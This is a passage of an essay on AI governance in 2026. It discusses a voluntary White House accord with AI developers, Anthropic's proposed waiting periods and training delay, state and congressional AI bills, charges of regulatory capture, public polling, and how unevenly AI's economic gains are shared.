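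On September 29, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development, so Gan expects it to leave the AI race unchanged. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, Open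 Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Within 17 days of Amodei's essay, an industry whose leaders had said they wanted to slow down had signed an accord that covers safety measures that cost companies money but does not address the pace of development.

### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

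The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The difference shows the pressure from investors and rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Grieco's k, which measures how much a state minds falling behind its rival, offers one way to interpret the two numbers. If Anthropic would wait at most 14 days alone and at most 60 to 90 days along with everyone else, its k would be between about 3 and 5. Falling behind would then hurt the company several times as much as an equal loss that everyone shared. But Amodei didn't present either number as a maximum, and he has said that the 14 days may grow.

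Both waits delay capability research by less than their full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. If a new model makes capability research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of d days sets that research back by d × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Effect of the new model on capability research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
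|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth faster | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| Five times as fast | 11 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

Companies give up the most by waiting when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei thinks the wait is most needed. That is good design for safety, but it also gives companies the strongest reason to evade the rule just when it matters. They could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable. Banks similarly wrote 364-day credit lines to avoid a rule that began at one year.

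Anthropic gave up more with its other measures. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse, according to Parekh. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic already employed more than 2,000 people in 2025, so these moves probably involve less than a tenth of its staff, but they include some of the people most important to its models' progress.

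If Anthropic had been six weeks further back on its recent growth path, its third-quarter revenue would have been about 16%, or $2.8 billion, lower. That is about nine times the rough estimate given earlier for its quarterly spending on computing power for safety research. Customers can keep buying the existing models, so the real loss should be much smaller unless some of them leave for a rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

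Anthropic's shares rose by 7% to 8% on the morning it announced the training delay, after falling below their offer price the week before. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Newly listed shares move a lot anyway, and these may have risen for other reasons. Investors may also have thought that the delay made an accident or a hostile law less likely. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the view that investors punish every delay severely.

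The episode also fits Anthropic's February promise to delay if it was leading and thought the risk significant. By autumn it was arguably leading. A leading company gives up less by waiting, because it can lose a few weeks and still be ahead. Some of what looks like a greater willingness to pay for safety may therefore reflect the smaller sacrifice required. Growth may have helped Anthropic build its lead, but it could not put every company ahead of the others.

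### What governments have required

In 2025, American federal policy mostly moved towards fewer rules. In January, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to report safety tests on their most powerful models. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the main requirements of the EU's AI Act, because the technical standards were not ready and it wanted to lighten the burden on European companies.

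The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic supported several of the state laws but argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was now advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

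These laws cost developers very little compared with their growth. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's law is $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about every hour and a half a year earlier. A penalty fixed in dollars deters a growing industry less each year, as in the model of early release by Choi and colleagues.

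Congress has not passed a comparable law. By December 4, 2026, its members had made three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

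Members of Congress are therefore at least proposing to accept delays. They have also moved faster than Congress did in the steamboat era, when 14 years passed between the first bill and the first weak law. But AI is also advancing faster than steamboats did. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than 20-fold in those 18 months.

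Control of Congress may change before any of the bills comes to a vote. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). A Republican president would still have to sign any bill they passed, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics think AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how lawmakers who know little about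 AI could ask the leading companies for advice and end up with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It argues that the Dodd–Frank Act had this effect on American banks after 2008.

This argument is weaker against a law that covers only companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei's would, because a small start-up would face none of the costs. But a speed limit could also protect the leading companies from competition with one another, much as members of a cartel profit by agreeing to produce less. If a common limit let every leading developer spend a tenth less on computing power without falling behind, Anthropic alone would save almost $1 billion a quarter at its recent rate of spending.

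Profit for AI companies would not prove that a rule slowing AI development was bad. In Frank and Sunstein's example, two workers would each gain from a ban on the risky job, and the ban would also make them safer. Whether the public gains from a slowdown depends on how much danger it removes and how much people lose by getting better AI later. Companies would have the same reason to support any rule that bound their rivals, whether or not it was useful, so their support alone is weak evidence that a rule is useful.

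The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June proposal explained how federal law would override state law in much more detail than it explained the safety tests, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Overriding state laws would save companies money immediately, while the benefits to the public depend on parts of the proposal that nobody has built yet. Anthropic argued that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed. It has also asked for the government to have the power to block Anthropic's own training runs, which suggests that it wants more than protection for itself.

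In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's objection is reasonable, since even a pause that binds everyone equally favours the leader. The waiting period may be fairer in this respect, since it would most restrict whoever has the most capable new model.

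Other critics think Anthropic has given up far too little. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and some argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement, Nolan reports. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco offices and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics think a company that believed its own warnings would stop, and they consider 14 days merely symbolic.

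Both groups of critics doubt that a company can judge well how much to spend on safety when it has so much to gain from the decision. The race models partly support them. In these models, a developer that maximises profit accepts much more risk than a household would, even if its leaders are honest about the danger.

### What the polls measure

Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% said it was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

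*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that many people fear AI will take their jobs, but that a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect. It also reports that answers vary with age and question wording. The two views are consistent if people expect AI to do a lot of good eventually but think it is arriving too quickly.

Rising incomes cannot explain much of this concern. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, while income per head rose by only about 2%. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which AI was in the news every day. The share was still about half in 2025.

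These polls don't measure what people would give up to slow AI down. Someone who would pay nothing for a slowdown and someone who would pay a tenth of their income can both say that AI is moving too fast. A Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 came closer by including a tradeoff. In that survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. But the question didn't specify how much slower, and people who don't expect to gain much from faster AI would not see slower development as a sacrifice.

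The best evidence on willingness to pay comes from surveys and wage data that link a sum of money to a stated reduction in risk, like those from Taiwan and Chengdu. The polls on AI include neither. They show that many Americans are worried and would probably welcome rules, but not that they would accept a noticeable loss of income to get them.

An Ipsos survey of 32 countries in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This roughly fits Jones's theory, which implies that people with lower incomes should accept more risk in return for growth. But the two groups also differ in how fast their economies have grown recently, how much they trust their governments and what they have heard about AI. Some Asian countries are also as rich as Europe, so income can explain at most part of the difference.

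### Who receives the growth

The wealth effect requires people to become richer, and most Americans have not become much richer because of AI. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with this share below half since records began in 1929. At that level, a fall of one percentage point in labour's share cancels out workers' gains from about 2% growth, which is nearly a year of growth at recent rates. Households also receive profits through shares and pensions, but the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of household-owned shares.

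Even if the wealth effect were strong, a small rise in income would hardly show up in polls that ask whether AI is moving too fast. If a household's income grows by 2% in a year and γ is 2, the amount it would pay for a given reduction in risk rises by a little over 4%, for example from $1,000 to about $1,043. The years since 2025 therefore provide almost no evidence about how ordinary households would behave if AI made them several times richer.

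The people whose wealth has risen many times over are mostly founders, investors and employees of AI companies. More than 1,100 of those employees signed the July letter, as the wealth effect would predict. However, they also know more than most people about the danger, and many joined their companies because they were already worried about it. Meanwhile, their employers kept competing to develop AI quickly.

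Who receives the growth also affects how much risk people should accept. Jones's rule, that AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk of extinction is below g/v(c), assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, g. If growth rates differ, each person should use the growth rate of their own consumption. The table applies the rule this way, with γ = 2, to an AI that raises total output by 10% a year.

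| Person's income | Own gain from AI, per year | Highest yearly risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 10% | 4.0% |
| Half the average | 2% | 0.8% |
| Half the average | Nothing | None |
| Average | 10% | 1.7% |
| Ten times the average | 10% | 0.14% |
| Ten times the average | 30% | 0.43% |

Poorer people should be the most willing to accept risk from AI only if they share in the gains. Someone on half the average income who receives a fifth of the general growth rate should accept less than half as much risk as an average earner who receives all of it. Poorer people who expect no gains would lose nothing from a delay, so they should favour caution at any growth rate. Cheap new medicines could change this, because they would lengthen poor people's lives even if their incomes stayed the same.

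Being left out of a boom could therefore lead voters to support restraint even if greater wealth would not. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* imagines an economy that grows rapidly while jobs disappear, and predicts that voters would be furious about being left out and might stop the boom altogether. They could do so without valuing safety more than before, or even thinking about extinction.

Denisenko and Sonin (2026), in *When the Middle Class Undermines Progress*, model when voters will support AI-friendly regulation and find that a larger middle class makes it harder to pass. Uncertainty can turn voters against such a reform because they fear losing from it, but detailed information about who will lose can also reduce support.

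A vote among 100 people, with invented numbers, shows how both can happen. Suppose 40 people know they will gain from faster AI. Of the other 60, 20 will gain $1,000 each and 40 will lose $1,000 each, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects to lose about $333 on average, so they vote against faster AI and defeat it, even though 60 of the 100 would have gained. Now suppose 45 people will gain $3,000 each and 55 will lose $1,000 each, but nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. Everyone expects to gain $800 on average and votes in favour, but if they learned beforehand who would lose, 55 would vote against. Forecasts of which occupations AI threatens differ widely, so many voters in 2026 are probably closer to the first case.

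Restraint of this kind is a poor substitute for paying for safety. Voters who fear for their jobs may demand limits on layoffs or on AI in particular professions, but those limits would do little about a dangerous model inside a company's laboratory. A company could also buy off the opposition without making anything safer. Anthropic's June proposals included wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net, according to Axios. Such measures would spread the gains, and in time they might make households rich enough to care more about survival. But they would also immediately give those households a reason to dislike delay. If AI raised a family's income by 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave that income about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been, while a family left out of the boom would lose nothing.
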